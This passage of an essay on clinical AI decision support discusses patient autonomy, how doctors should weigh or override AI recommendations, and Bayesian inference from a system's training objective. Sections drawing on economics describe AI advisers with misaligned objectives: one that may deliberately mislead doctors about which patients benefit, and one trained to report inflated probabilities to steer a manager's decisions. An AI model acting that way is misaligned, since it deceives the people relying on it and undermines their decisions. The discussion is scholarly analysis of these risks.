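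*Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* uses the republican idea of freedom, on which a person is free if nobody has arbitrary power over her. It proposes telling patients what role AI plays in their care, and concludes that some uses of black-box systems can respect their autonomy if three conditions are met. The republican idea also suggests a different objection to the doctor who asks for trust, which is that he took a power his patient hadn't given him. If she had asked him to choose for her and could have changed her mind at any time, he would not have overstepped, even though she would have understood no more about the treatment.

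I think this is the strongest of the three objections. Muralidharan and colleagues say that patients are entitled to understand why a treatment fits their values, but a patient can decline an explanation she is entitled to. Someone with months to live may not want to spend her time evaluating arguments about chemotherapy. Gerdes points out that too much information can undermine a patient's autonomy. A patient with an unranked list of treatments may have to compare them two at a time until she is exhausted. Gerdes therefore defends ranked recommendations, such as those from XDECIDE, a cancer system. Human experts discuss its rankings before the patient and her oncologist each suggest a preferred treatment.

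The patient's choice can't solve every problem. The blog post notes that some patients are unconscious, that it makes no sense to ask two patients which of them should be treated first, and that most people would struggle to compare a new technology with a doctor's judgement. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* also argues that informed consent can't make up for an AI system's shortcomings, because patients can't be expected to assess or correct them. These are good reasons for hospitals to test a system before offering it to anyone, but they don't show that a competent patient shouldn't be allowed to rely on one that has passed. She has to know that the system exists, however, so if doctors have no duty to disclose their use of AI, as Hatherley now argues, some patients will never get to choose.

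The woman with pelvic pain also has an advantage over Alice, because the system's success rate measures what she wants, relief from pain. Alice could still decide to rely on Bob's algorithm, but he should first tell her that its good record may not show how well it helps patients live until a particular date.

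## The case for treating the recommendation as one opinion among several

Bob let the algorithm's recommendation settle the matter. He could instead have treated it like a colleague's opinion, which he would take seriously but not necessarily follow. Several writers recommend something like this, but they disagree about how much weight the recommendation deserves and what a doctor should do when it conflicts with her own judgment.

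### Replacing evidence or adding to it

Linda Zagzebski applies Joseph Raz's account of political authority to belief, arguing that an authority's word is a pre-emptive reason, which replaces one's own evidence. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) quote a similar definition of authority over beliefs from Arnon Keren in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. The main argument for this view is that a good authority has already considered what her listeners know. If they weigh their own evidence against her verdict, they count that evidence twice, and will sometimes reject a verdict that was more likely to be right than theirs.

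Jennifer Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose word we add to our other evidence. She objects that people who have set aside everything they know can't recognise an outrageous mistake. If a dosing system recommended ten times the usual amount of chemotherapy, a doctor who had set aside all her own knowledge would give it. A defender of Zagzebski could reply that such an output shows the system has stopped working and is no longer an authority. But the doctor needs her own knowledge of doses to notice this, so the recommendation can't have replaced all of it.

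The two views can lead to different treatments. Suppose again that the system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80% of the time, but that their errors are now independent. If the system's recommendation replaces the doctor's evidence, she should be 90% confident in it even when she disagrees. If she adds it to her evidence instead, her confidence should depend on how often the system is right when they disagree. The system is right and she is wrong in 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, of all cases, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. The system is therefore right in 18 out of 26 disagreements, or 69%, so she should still follow it, but less confidently.

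Now suppose she has just received a test result that the system doesn't have, and she is right 98% of the time when she has such results. The same calculation gives a 1.8% chance (0.9 × 0.02) that the system is right and she is wrong, and a 9.8% chance (0.1 × 0.98) that she is right and the system is wrong. The chance that the system is right when they disagree falls to about 16%, so she should override it. If she had let the recommendation replace her own evidence, she would still be following it.

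If the test result had also been in the system's input, the doctor couldn't count it as a separate reason against the recommendation. The case for letting the recommendation replace her own evidence is therefore stronger when the system has all her information than when she knows something it lacks. With an opaque system she often can't tell which is true, but Bob knows that the birth wasn't in the algorithm's input, so he can take it into account without counting it twice.

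### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argued in 2024 that an AI system can't be an expert or an authority on its own, because it lacks the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They allow that a person who has learned to use a system well can form a kind of joint expert with it. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* summarises a similar argument by Kerasidou and Kerasidou, that authority in medicine depends on scientific method, theoretical understanding and the practice of justifying decisions, and that recognising statistical patterns isn't enough.

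These arguments identify something that human experts have and AI systems lack, but it is less clear that an adviser must have it before a doctor can defer. A thermometer has no understanding of fever, yet a nurse who has felt a patient's forehead should normally replace her estimate with the reading. She should distrust the reading if she has relevant evidence that it doesn't reflect, such as knowing that the patient has just drunk hot tea.

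Pozzi and colleagues accept that some systems can work almost like this, such as software that detects diabetic eye disease in images, but they think most outputs need to be weighed against other evidence about the patient. Clinicians differ about how much an AI's opinion is worth. In the interviews reported in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some clinicians who consulted AI about possible melanomas compared it to a more expert colleague, and others to a peer or someone less expert.

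### Calling a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, would use an AI system to determine when a doctor needs a colleague's opinion, though they don't think it can take the colleague's place. Under their "rule of disagreement", the doctor makes her own diagnosis before the system gives one. She can go ahead if the two match, but must ask another doctor if they conflict. Breast screening in Germany already requires a second expert to check the first one's diagnosis, and the rule would save the second expert's time whenever the system's diagnosis matched the first expert's.

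Kempt and Nagel start with two equally qualified doctors who disagree. Each should lose some confidence, because the other has the same evidence and is just as likely to be right. They can then compare reasons until one persuades the other or they realise that they need another test. A diagnostic system can't discuss its reasons in this way. A doctor could adjust its settings until it gave an answer she found sensible, but that answer would only repeat her own opinion. They argue that explanation tools such as LIME don't solve the problem, because she has to read her own assumptions into the results.

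Language models have since weakened this argument, because a doctor can give a model her reasons and get a relevant reply. But the model may then shift towards her diagnosis even if she is wrong, so its later agreement can be weaker evidence than its first answer.

Kempt and Nagel also argue from responsibility. They imagine a doctor who asks a very reliable colleague for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say we wouldn't allow her simply to adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. But his death doesn't make the diagnosis less likely to be correct, and she could adopt it and take responsibility herself. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes Parsons and Rodman's argument that doctors should remain accountable for treatment decisions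 however accurate AI becomes. Keeping doctors accountable doesn't by itself require a second doctor.

Kempt and Nagel concede that the rule gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive. They would make an exception where no doctor is available, since a diagnosis from a machine may be better than none. In a blog post about the paper, they also foresee doctors looking at the system's answer first and fitting their own diagnosis to it. They suggest that designers could prevent this by building systems that respond only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

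### What agreement is worth

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. Two doctors may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and a careful doctor would want to know which. If she can't find out why an opaque system disagrees with her, she can't find out why it agrees either. By Kempt and Nagel's reasoning, she would need a second doctor every time, and the system would only create more work.

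Pozzi and colleagues add that the rule turns the system into a "confirmation machine". They cite Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which a doctor becomes surer of a wrong diagnosis because the AI makes the same mistake. The worry is realistic. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* studied clinicians who used AI information when deciding whether to give fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure. When they agreed with the AI, it was most often confirming a plan they already had, and this could make them more confident.

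How serious this is depends on how often the doctor and the system make the same mistakes. If the doctor and system in the earlier example make independent errors, they agree in 74 cases out of 100 and are both wrong in 2 of those. If the doctor makes every mistake the system makes, they agree in 90 cases and are both wrong in 10. In either case, agreement should raise her confidence in her diagnosis from 80% to at least 89%, and disagreement should lower it to 31% or less. Kempt and Nagel are therefore right that second doctors should review the disagreements first. But a hospital that never checked the agreements would miss all the shared mistakes, so it should also have a second doctor review a random sample of the agreements.

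The rule also depends on how well the second doctor settles disagreements. If their errors are independent, the first doctor and the system disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the system is right in 18 of them. A second doctor who is also right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of both, would choose correctly in about 21 of the 26. Patients would then get about 93 correct diagnoses out of 100, compared with 90 if the first doctor always followed the system. But doctors with similar training may make similar mistakes. If the second doctor chose correctly in fewer than 18 of the 26, patients would get more correct diagnoses if the first doctor always followed the system.

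A companion paper, *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022), gives the system a larger role than confirmation, though it doesn't answer Jongsma and Sand. It describes three breast cancer patients. In the first case, the conflict arises because the doctor has miscopied the patient's history. In the second, the system has misread the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no symptoms. In the third, the system finds early cancer and the doctor finds none, but she can see how the images might support its answer. The paper calls only the third a "meaningful disagreement". The doctor may make the final decision, and has a "prerogative to be wrong", but she must give reasons for rejecting the system's diagnosis, just as she would for rejecting a colleague's.

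This is more flexible than the rule, but the doctor must find the system's answer intelligible. If the system is opaque, she can only imagine how it might have reached that answer. Kempt and Nagel made a similar criticism of explanation tools, which leave the doctor to supply the reasons herself.

If the rule of disagreement were applied to treatment, Bob would consult another oncologist. She could tell him whether chemotherapy was medically reasonable, but she would know no more than he does about the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation, and less about Alice. If Bob had favoured palliative care from the start, he would have agreed with the algorithm, and the rule would have let him go ahead without anyone needing to mention the birth.

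### A small lung clot

Pozzi and colleagues accept that deferring to the system, overruling it or calling a second doctor may each be right on occasion, but they reject all three as general rules. Their main example is a 75-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has had bleeding in the gut before. A scan shows a small clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries.

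Untreated lung clots can be fatal, and doctors usually give anticoagulants, which stop clots from growing but can cause serious bleeding. A small clot may not need treatment in someone who bleeds easily. The evidence is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to monitor the patient closely without them. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences, worries about taking anticoagulants.

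Pozzi and colleagues argue that the doctor in their example, Dr Parker, shouldn't simply defer to the AI system PE-TER, because she can see the patient's condition and hear the patient's worries, while PE-TER mostly compares recorded data with earlier cases. They also think that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs. But they stipulate that PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians, so their example doesn't test the view that doctors should follow a system with a clearly better record. It is a stronger objection to Grote and Berens, who suggested deferring to a comparably confident algorithm.

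The paper objects to overruling the AI partly because many guidelines let doctors override AI without specifying when they should. It cites the 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after staff overruled a computerised safety system. Dr Parker would also lose the benefit of PE-TER if she dismissed its advice whenever she disagreed. Calling a second doctor could delay treatment, and the new doctor might propose a third option, such as clot-dissolving drugs.

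Pozzi and colleagues suggest that PE-TER's advice might lead Dr Parker to choose a short course of anticoagulants, a compromise between its plan and hers. Whether this is wise depends on the effects of a short course. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 patients. Its last two columns show the total harm, first if a serious clot is as bad as a serious bleed, then if it is twice as bad.

| Treatment | Serious clots | Serious bleeds | Harm if equally bad | Harm if clots count double |
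|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 40 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Full dose | 10 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Short course, halfway on both risks | 25 | 35 | 60 | 85 |
| Short course, most of the benefit | 15 | 25 | 40 | 55 |

If a short course falls halfway between the other treatments on both risks, it is never the best choice, however the patient weighs clots against bleeds. It is worth choosing only if it prevents most of the clots while causing few of the extra bleeds. Whether it does is a question for clinical trials, and the disagreement between doctor and system doesn't help to answer it.

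### Finding the source of the disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues' best suggestion is that Dr Parker should ask what the disagreement is about. They distinguish disagreements about evidence, about how to weigh it and about values. They also list responses, such as reconsidering, gathering more evidence, repeating a test, changing a dose or referring the patient to a specialist. They don't say in detail which response suits which disagreement, but their example suggests some answers.

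If PE-TER has only the scan and the medical record, while Dr Parker has also examined the patient, they may disagree because their evidence differs. She should ask whether what she has seen would change the recommendation, and enter it into the system if she can. If they have the same evidence, they may be weighing the risks differently. PE-TER's recommendation may guard against a larger clot and Dr Parker's against a bleed, so both could be called cautious. More tests might not settle this, but better figures on how often each harm occurs could help. If they predict the same outcomes but still recommend different treatments, the disagreement is about values, and the patient should decide. On the table's figures, a patient choosing between monitoring and a full dose should prefer monitoring if a clot and a bleed are equally bad to them, but a full dose if a clot is twice as bad.

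Opacity hides the source of the disagreement. PE-TER may have missed the earlier bleeding, or may have taken it into account but given more weight to the danger of the clot. The paper acknowledges that this gets harder to tell as a system uses more kinds of data. Kempt and Nagel mention the simple test of changing an input to see whether the output changes. Dr Parker could enter a more recent or more severe bleed. If PE-TER then recommended monitoring, it would evidently be taking bleeding into account, and the disagreement would more likely be about how much weight to give it. If PE-TER recommended a full dose however severe she made the bleed, she would have good reason to think that it was missing something important.

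Consulting the patient may mean admitting that the doctor and the system disagree. *Computer Says*, by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, recommends "epistemic humility", which includes being willing to tell others the limits of one's knowledge. But this candour may reduce the patient's trust. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) reports a Penn State study in which people consulted an AI-powered "doctor" called Dr Alex. Disagreement with a chatbot lowered their confidence in Dr Alex's recommendation, and agreement raised it, though only when Dr Alex seemed more human-like. The study doesn't show how patients would react to a human doctor who explained the disagreement well. Some loss of confidence may also be appropriate, since patients shouldn't feel certain about a close decision.

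### When time is short

Pozzi and colleagues reject a second opinion on the lung clot partly because treatment has to be prompt, but many of their own suggestions, such as repeating the scan, also take time. Dr Parker probably has time to phone a colleague if the patient is stable enough to monitor. If the patient is deteriorating, she may not have time for a call or a repeat scan.

A doctor who suspends judgement still acts on one of the two opinions, and it may not be the one more likely to be right. While Dr Parker reconsiders, her patient is under observation without anticoagulants, which is what she wanted in the first place. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a digestive problem and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the hospital's system reports a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate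 admission. Keeping this patient in hospital while the doctor thinks is most of what the system recommended.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't have a standard protocol for all disagreements, because the causes vary too much and both sides may be wrong. In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that doctors don't know how to use advice that conflicts with their beliefs, even when it would lead them to the right answer. They think structured protocols for interacting with algorithms may help.

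A protocol could require the doctor to commit to a view before seeing the recommendation, check whether the system had the facts she considers decisive, and ask what the patient wants, without fixing in advance whose view prevails. For emergencies, a hospital could add a default of following whichever of doctor or system has the better record in such cases, unless the doctor can name an important fact that the system lacked. This default would help in the cardiac case if the hospital knew how often the system's alarms were right. It wouldn't settle the lung-clot case, because PE-TER and the clinicians perform equally well, but the patient there can talk and has already told Dr Parker about being afraid of anticoagulants.

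## What a doctor can infer from knowing the objective

A doctor who treats a recommendation as evidence needs to know what it is evidence of. Muralidharan and colleagues hold that the training objective "does not tell us anything about whether Bob should defer", since he can't tell whether the algorithm predicted that chemotherapy would cause severe suffering or that it would fail.

Bob can't be certain of the reason, but he can estimate how likely each one is. His estimate depends on the AI's objective, and he can calculate how much using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

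### Alice's case in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Before consulting the algorithm, Bob thinks that with chemotherapy Alice has a 70% chance of living past six months with moderate suffering, a 20% chance of living that long with severe suffering, and a 10% chance of dying before the birth. He therefore puts her chance of seeing the birth at 90%.

Suppose a system that maximises QALYs recommends palliative care to 10% of patients in the first situation, 80% in the second and 95% in the third. It usually does so when the suffering would be severe, because months of severe suffering add few QALYs. Bayes' rule gives Bob his new probability for each situation:

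P(situation | advice) = P(situation) × P(advice | situation) / P(advice).

Of 1,000 patients like Alice, if all were given chemotherapy, 700 would reach the birth with moderate suffering, 200 would reach it with severe suffering, and 100 would not reach it. The system recommends palliative care to 70 of the first group, 160 of the second and 95 of the third, or 325 in all. With chemotherapy, 230 of those 325 would reach the birth. So given a recommendation of palliative care, Alice's chance of reaching the birth with chemotherapy is about 71%, down from 90%.

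Now suppose the system maximises length of life instead. It ignores suffering, so it recommends palliative care to only 5% of patients in each of the first two situations, but to 90% of those for whom chemotherapy would fail. That is 35, 10 and 90 patients, or 135 in total. With chemotherapy, only 45 of them would have lived until the birth. So if this system recommends palliative care for Alice, her chance of living until the birth with chemotherapy falls to about 33%.

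| What Bob knows | Sees the birth, moderate suffering | Sees the birth, severe suffering | Dies before the birth | Total chance of seeing the birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from any system | 70% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| QALY-maximiser recommends palliative care | 22% | 49% | 29% | 71% |
| Life-maximiser recommends palliative care | 26% | 7% | 67% | 33% |

If Bob thought the two objectives equally likely, he would arrive at 60%, which is too low for one system and much too high for the other. Knowing the objective lets him read the QALY-maximiser's advice mainly as a warning about suffering, and the life-maximiser's as a warning that the treatment won't work.

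### What Bob still has to ask

What Alice should do depends on how she values the outcomes as well as on these probabilities. Assume for simplicity that she would die before the birth if she chose palliative care, and score that option 0. Suppose she scores seeing the birth after moderate suffering at +10, and having chemotherapy but dying before the birth at −4. Bob doesn't know how she would score seeing the birth after severe suffering. It might be +5 if she would think it worthwhile, or −5 if she would find it unbearable.

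Bob can use the AI's objective to decide what to ask the patient. Before the advice, chemotherapy is the better choice whether or not she would accept severe suffering. After the QALY-maximiser recommends palliative care, chemotherapy has an average score of +3.4 if she would accept severe suffering and −1.5 if she wouldn't, so the better choice depends on her answer. After the life-maximiser's advice, the averages are +0.3 and −0.4, so neither option is clearly better. Severe suffering is then unlikely, and Bob should mostly ask whether she would go through chemotherapy for a one-in-three chance of seeing the birth.

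Muralidharan and colleagues are therefore right that Bob can't just follow the system when its objective matches Alice's values and override it when it doesn't. The QALY-maximiser gives no weight to the date of the birth, yet its advice is right for an Alice who couldn't bear severe suffering. The life-maximiser shares the wish of a more tolerant Alice to live longer, and she should still, narrowly, reject its advice. But it doesn't follow that the objective tells Bob nothing. That would be true only if knowing it made no difference to how he read the advice. (Their moral claim, that Alice should be able to see why a treatment suits her, doesn't depend on this one.)

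### Where the rates would come from

Bob needs to know how often the system recommends palliative care in each situation. The objective and the error rate give him a rough idea, if the system learned the objective its makers state. Exact figures would be hard to get, because nobody finds out how chemotherapy would have gone for a patient who didn't have it. The makers would need records of patients who had chemotherapy regardless of what the system recommended.

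The calculation also assumes that, given the situation, the advice is independent of Bob's own evidence. If the system used only facts that Bob had already weighed correctly, its advice should not change his judgement.

People may make little use of such rates even when they have them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. The participants then saw an AI recommendation, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could change their estimate. The researchers told half of them that the AI was right about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

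On those rates, and assuming independence, someone who began with an estimate of 45% should raise it to 69% when the AI favoured "over". Participants who began between 40% and 50% raised theirs by only about 8 points on average, and those who knew the rates updated much like those who didn't. Some caution made sense, because the AI had judged the same photograph. But participants' final estimates were on the right side of 50% only 66% of the time, while the AI was right 76% of the time. These were lay people judging ages, so the experiment is only weak evidence about doctors.

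### When a mismatch changes the choice

A system can weigh outcomes differently from the patient and still recommend the treatment she would choose. Suppose that, compared with palliative care, chemotherapy gains a patient t units of time and costs her c units of comfort. She gives time a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and comfort a weight of 1 − w. Chemotherapy is better for her if wt > (1 − w)c, which means that

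w > c / (t + c).

The right-hand side is the weight at which her choice switches, and it has the same form as the threshold for a biopsy. If chemotherapy adds 3 units of time and reduces comfort by 2, the switching point is 0.4. A system that gave time a weight of 0.3 would recommend palliative care, which would be right for a patient whose weight was 0.35 but wrong for one whose weight was 0.8. If the system estimates t and c correctly, a mismatch leads to the wrong treatment only when the switching point lies between the system's weight and the patient's.

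If chemotherapy added 9 units of time and reduced comfort by 1 unit, the switching point would be 0.1, and all three weights would favour chemotherapy. Sometimes there is no switching point, because one option is better on every outcome. Antibiotics for bacterial meningitis make a patient more likely to survive and more likely to recover well, so a system trained to optimise only survival and one trained to optimise only recovery would both recommend them. The doctor can then ignore the objective and ask whether she or the system is more likely to be right about the facts. This is hard to judge from a bare ranking if she doesn't already know how the options compare, because the ranking shows neither t nor c.

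A mismatch can even help if the system offers a shortlist and a person makes the final choice. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who prefers the first of three routes but mistakenly ranks the second above it one time in ten. A navigation app that shared her preferences would offer the first two routes, and she would still choose wrongly one time in ten. An app that ranked the third route above the second would offer the first and third, and she would always choose correctly. A doctor could use this only if she knew which treatments she tended to confuse, and then she could instead take more care over them.

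A calibrated probability mostly avoids the problem, because the patient can apply her own threshold to it. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explain that someone who acts on calibrated probabilities can trust her estimate of how well her choices will turn out on average. *U-Calibration* (2023) judges forecasts by how useful they are to someone whose aims the forecaster doesn't know, and proves that calibrated forecasts meet this standard. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes "omniprediction", in which developers train one predictor to serve users who weigh errors differently.

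But a calibrated system isn't necessarily accurate. In the lecture notes' example, a system that gives every patient the average rate is calibrated, but the doctor learns nothing from it about the individual patient. Calibration therefore leaves the maker some room to pursue its own aims. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) studies how to choose the predictor that best serves the sender (here, the maker) from among those calibrated for the decision at hand.

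Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have a 2% chance of cancer and half have a 12% chance, and that all of them would want a biopsy if the chance were above 5%. A system that gave each group its correct figure would be calibrated and would lead to 500 biopsies. A system that gave everyone 7% would also be calibrated, but would lead to 1,000 biopsies. A company that sold biopsy needles would prefer the second system, so a doctor should ask how well a system separates patients as well as whether its figures are calibrated.

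| What the doctor has | How much the objective matters | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| A calibrated probability of an outcome the patient cares about | Little, if the system separates high-risk from low-risk patients | Apply the patient's own threshold |
| A ranking in which one option is better on every outcome | Little | Go by whichever of doctor and system is more accurate in such cases |
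| Options that trade one outcome for another, with reliable figures for each | Little | Give the patient the figures and help her weigh them |
| Options that trade one outcome for another, a ranking only, and a known objective | A great deal | Work out which outcomes the advice is evidence about, and ask the patient about those |
| The same, but with an unknown objective | A great deal, but she can't allow for it | Ask the makers for the objective, and until they give it, don't defer on the strength of the system's record alone |

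### Advisers with aims of their own

Economists have studied a similar problem with human advisers for decades. In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a well-informed adviser sends a message to someone who then makes a decision affecting them both. The adviser can exaggerate without penalty, and the decision-maker knows this. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

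Suppose the right dose for a patient could be anything from 0 to 100 mg, with every dose equally likely. The adviser knows the right dose but wants the doctor to give 10 mg more. If she trusted exact figures, the adviser would add 10 mg to each, so she can't trust them. She can trust him if he says only whether the right dose is below or above 30 mg, and she then gives the middle of that range, 15 or 65 mg. He gains nothing by lying, because he prefers 15 mg when the right dose is below 30 and 65 mg when it is above. When the right dose is exactly 30 mg, he wants her to give 40, which is 25 mg away from both.

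Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the decision-maker should hand the decision to the adviser instead of consulting him, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. In the dosing example, an adviser with full control would always give 10 mg too much. The doctor's typical error (the root mean square) would be about 18 mg if she consulted him and decided for herself, and about 29 mg if she ignored him and always gave 50 mg, so she should let him decide. If he wanted to give 30 mg too much, she would do slightly better on her own.

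This seems to favour deferring to Bob's algorithm, but Bob is choosing between two treatments, and he knows about the birth. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies two-option decisions, such as whether a journal editor should accept a paper. If the editor has no information of her own and the referee's bias is small, consulting him gives the same result as letting him decide, but if she does have information, consulting him is better. The paper also cites earlier work by Ottaviani in which uncertainty about the adviser's bias favours consulting, even in Crawford and Sobel's model.

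Uncertainty about an adviser's bias is normal with AI. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) object that models like Dessein's assume the decision-maker knows this bias. They prove that handing over every possible decision is rational only if the agent's values almost perfectly match one's own, but that handing over particular decisions can be rational despite a mismatch.

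In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, and its owner must decide whether to open it and take what is inside. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. An adviser learns one value that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her aims and decided for her, she would average 2.33. But he is equally likely to overvalue every prize by 4 or undervalue every prize by 3, so she would average only 1.92. The harm from his different aims slightly outweighs the benefit of his extra knowledge. A hospital could make the same comparison for one type of decision without trusting the AI system with any others.

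In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI whose objective might be to cause harm. Suppose a treatment helps 40% of patients, and the AI receives one new fact that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, and the AI reports this. At worst, it reports that two-thirds of the larger group would benefit when none of them would. The doctor can't detect the lie from the overall rate, because two-thirds of 60% is the 40% she expected. Fudenberg and Liang suggest limiting the damage by giving the AI only facts that single out small groups of patients. The objective of Bob's algorithm isn't to harm Alice, so their worst case exaggerates his risk. But their example shows that a system's figures can match the known overall success rate and still identify the wrong patients.

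### Where the analogy fails

Crawford and Sobel's adviser exaggerates because he expects the doctor to respond to what he says. Bob's algorithm learned to reproduce labels. Once its weights are fixed, its output for Alice doesn't depend on what Bob will do with it. If a dosing system always recommended 10 mg too much, a doctor could learn this from its record and subtract 10 mg, and the system wouldn't raise its next recommendation to compensate.

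Some of the economists' advice therefore doesn't apply to a fixed AI system. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, but that result depends on an agent who changes his proposals because someone might block them. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) found that a leader may need to exclude a like-minded adviser to keep a better-informed but more biased one truthful. Bob can overrule a fixed system, or consult a second one, without changing what the first one recommends.

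The strategic problem returns if developers train a system to influence the final decision. Xu and Dean's *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) imagines a loan manager who treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. An algorithm that had learned how he responds could report 94% so that he acted as if the chance were 80%. If he realised this and adjusted, and the algorithm's objective favoured different decisions from his own, it would end up giving him only ranges, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Retraining a hospital system to reduce how often doctors override it could push it in the same direction.

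Even when the system is fixed, its makers can choose its training objective strategically. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, treat a model's fixed weights as a commitment by the company that deploys it. In their example, a doctor consults several models whose objectives each reward good treatment but also favour one manufacturer's drugs. Because each drug has only one manufacturer, these biases cancel out when averaged. The paper proves that if some weighted average of the models' objectives comes close to the doctor's, competition between the companies can, under certain conditions, serve her about as well as a perfectly aligned model would.

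One result about biased advisers applies well to AI systems, because it depends only on what an adviser tends to recommend, not why. Following an earlier model by Calvert, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser is a particularly useful warning. A system that maximises length of life will seldom recommend palliative care, which is why that recommendation so sharply lowered the estimated chance that Alice would see the birth.

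For the same reason, Bob could learn more from two systems with different known objectives than from either alone. Suppose the QALY-maximiser recommended palliative care and the life-maximiser recommended chemotherapy. If their errors were independent, then under the same invented rates, chemotherapy would give Alice a 96% chance of seeing the birth but a 67% chance of severe suffering. Two systems trained on similar records would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true figures would be less clear-cut. But Bob could still infer from the disagreement that chemotherapy was likely to give Alice the time she wanted, and that he should ask her how much she was willing to suffer for it.

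## How far trained objectives depart from patients' values in practice

Bob could read his algorithm's advice as a warning about suffering because he knew what its makers had trained it to maximise. But makers often can't measure what they care about, so they train on a substitute that hospitals already record. A doctor who relies on the stated goal will then misread the output, even if she reasons carefully.

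### Spending as a stand-in for need

In the best-known example, US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra nursing support and appointments. The hospitals wanted to reach people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital.

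The algorithm forecast spending well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because Black patients had more trouble getting care and trusted it less. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were. If the hospital had replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

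So a calibrated score can still mislead if it predicts an outcome that patients don't care about. Testing the algorithm against its own label would not have revealed this problem.

The researchers then trained new models that differed only in their labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Each model also predicted the other models' outcomes reasonably well, so a hospital that compared only their accuracy might have found little reason to prefer one.

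Doctors did little to correct the problem. They could also enrol patients with lower scores, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients at each level of risk, the figure would have been 18.3% had it picked them at random and 26.9% had it picked those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with spending, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. When the paper came out, they still hoped to include the change in a later version of the product.

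*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* has since presented AEquity, a method for catching such labels earlier. In the same spending example, it identified the less biased label from the records of only 1,024 patients. A 2024 US federal rule forbids healthcare providers to discriminate through decision-support tools and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that might discriminate. Providers had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that changing priorities and a major reorganisation of the health department had left enforcement uncertain.

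Analysts have begun to let language models choose what to predict. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave 11 models a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data and asked for code to predict patients' costs. The aim was to predict what patients would cost without the programme, but some had already been in it, and the extra care may have changed their costs. A similar problem affected the pneumonia network, where intensive care made patients with asthma look safe. Without a hint, none of 180 responses from older models and only 3 of 150 from newer ones dealt with the problem. Nearly all the newer models' responses did when the prompt included an explanation of how enrolment affects later costs.

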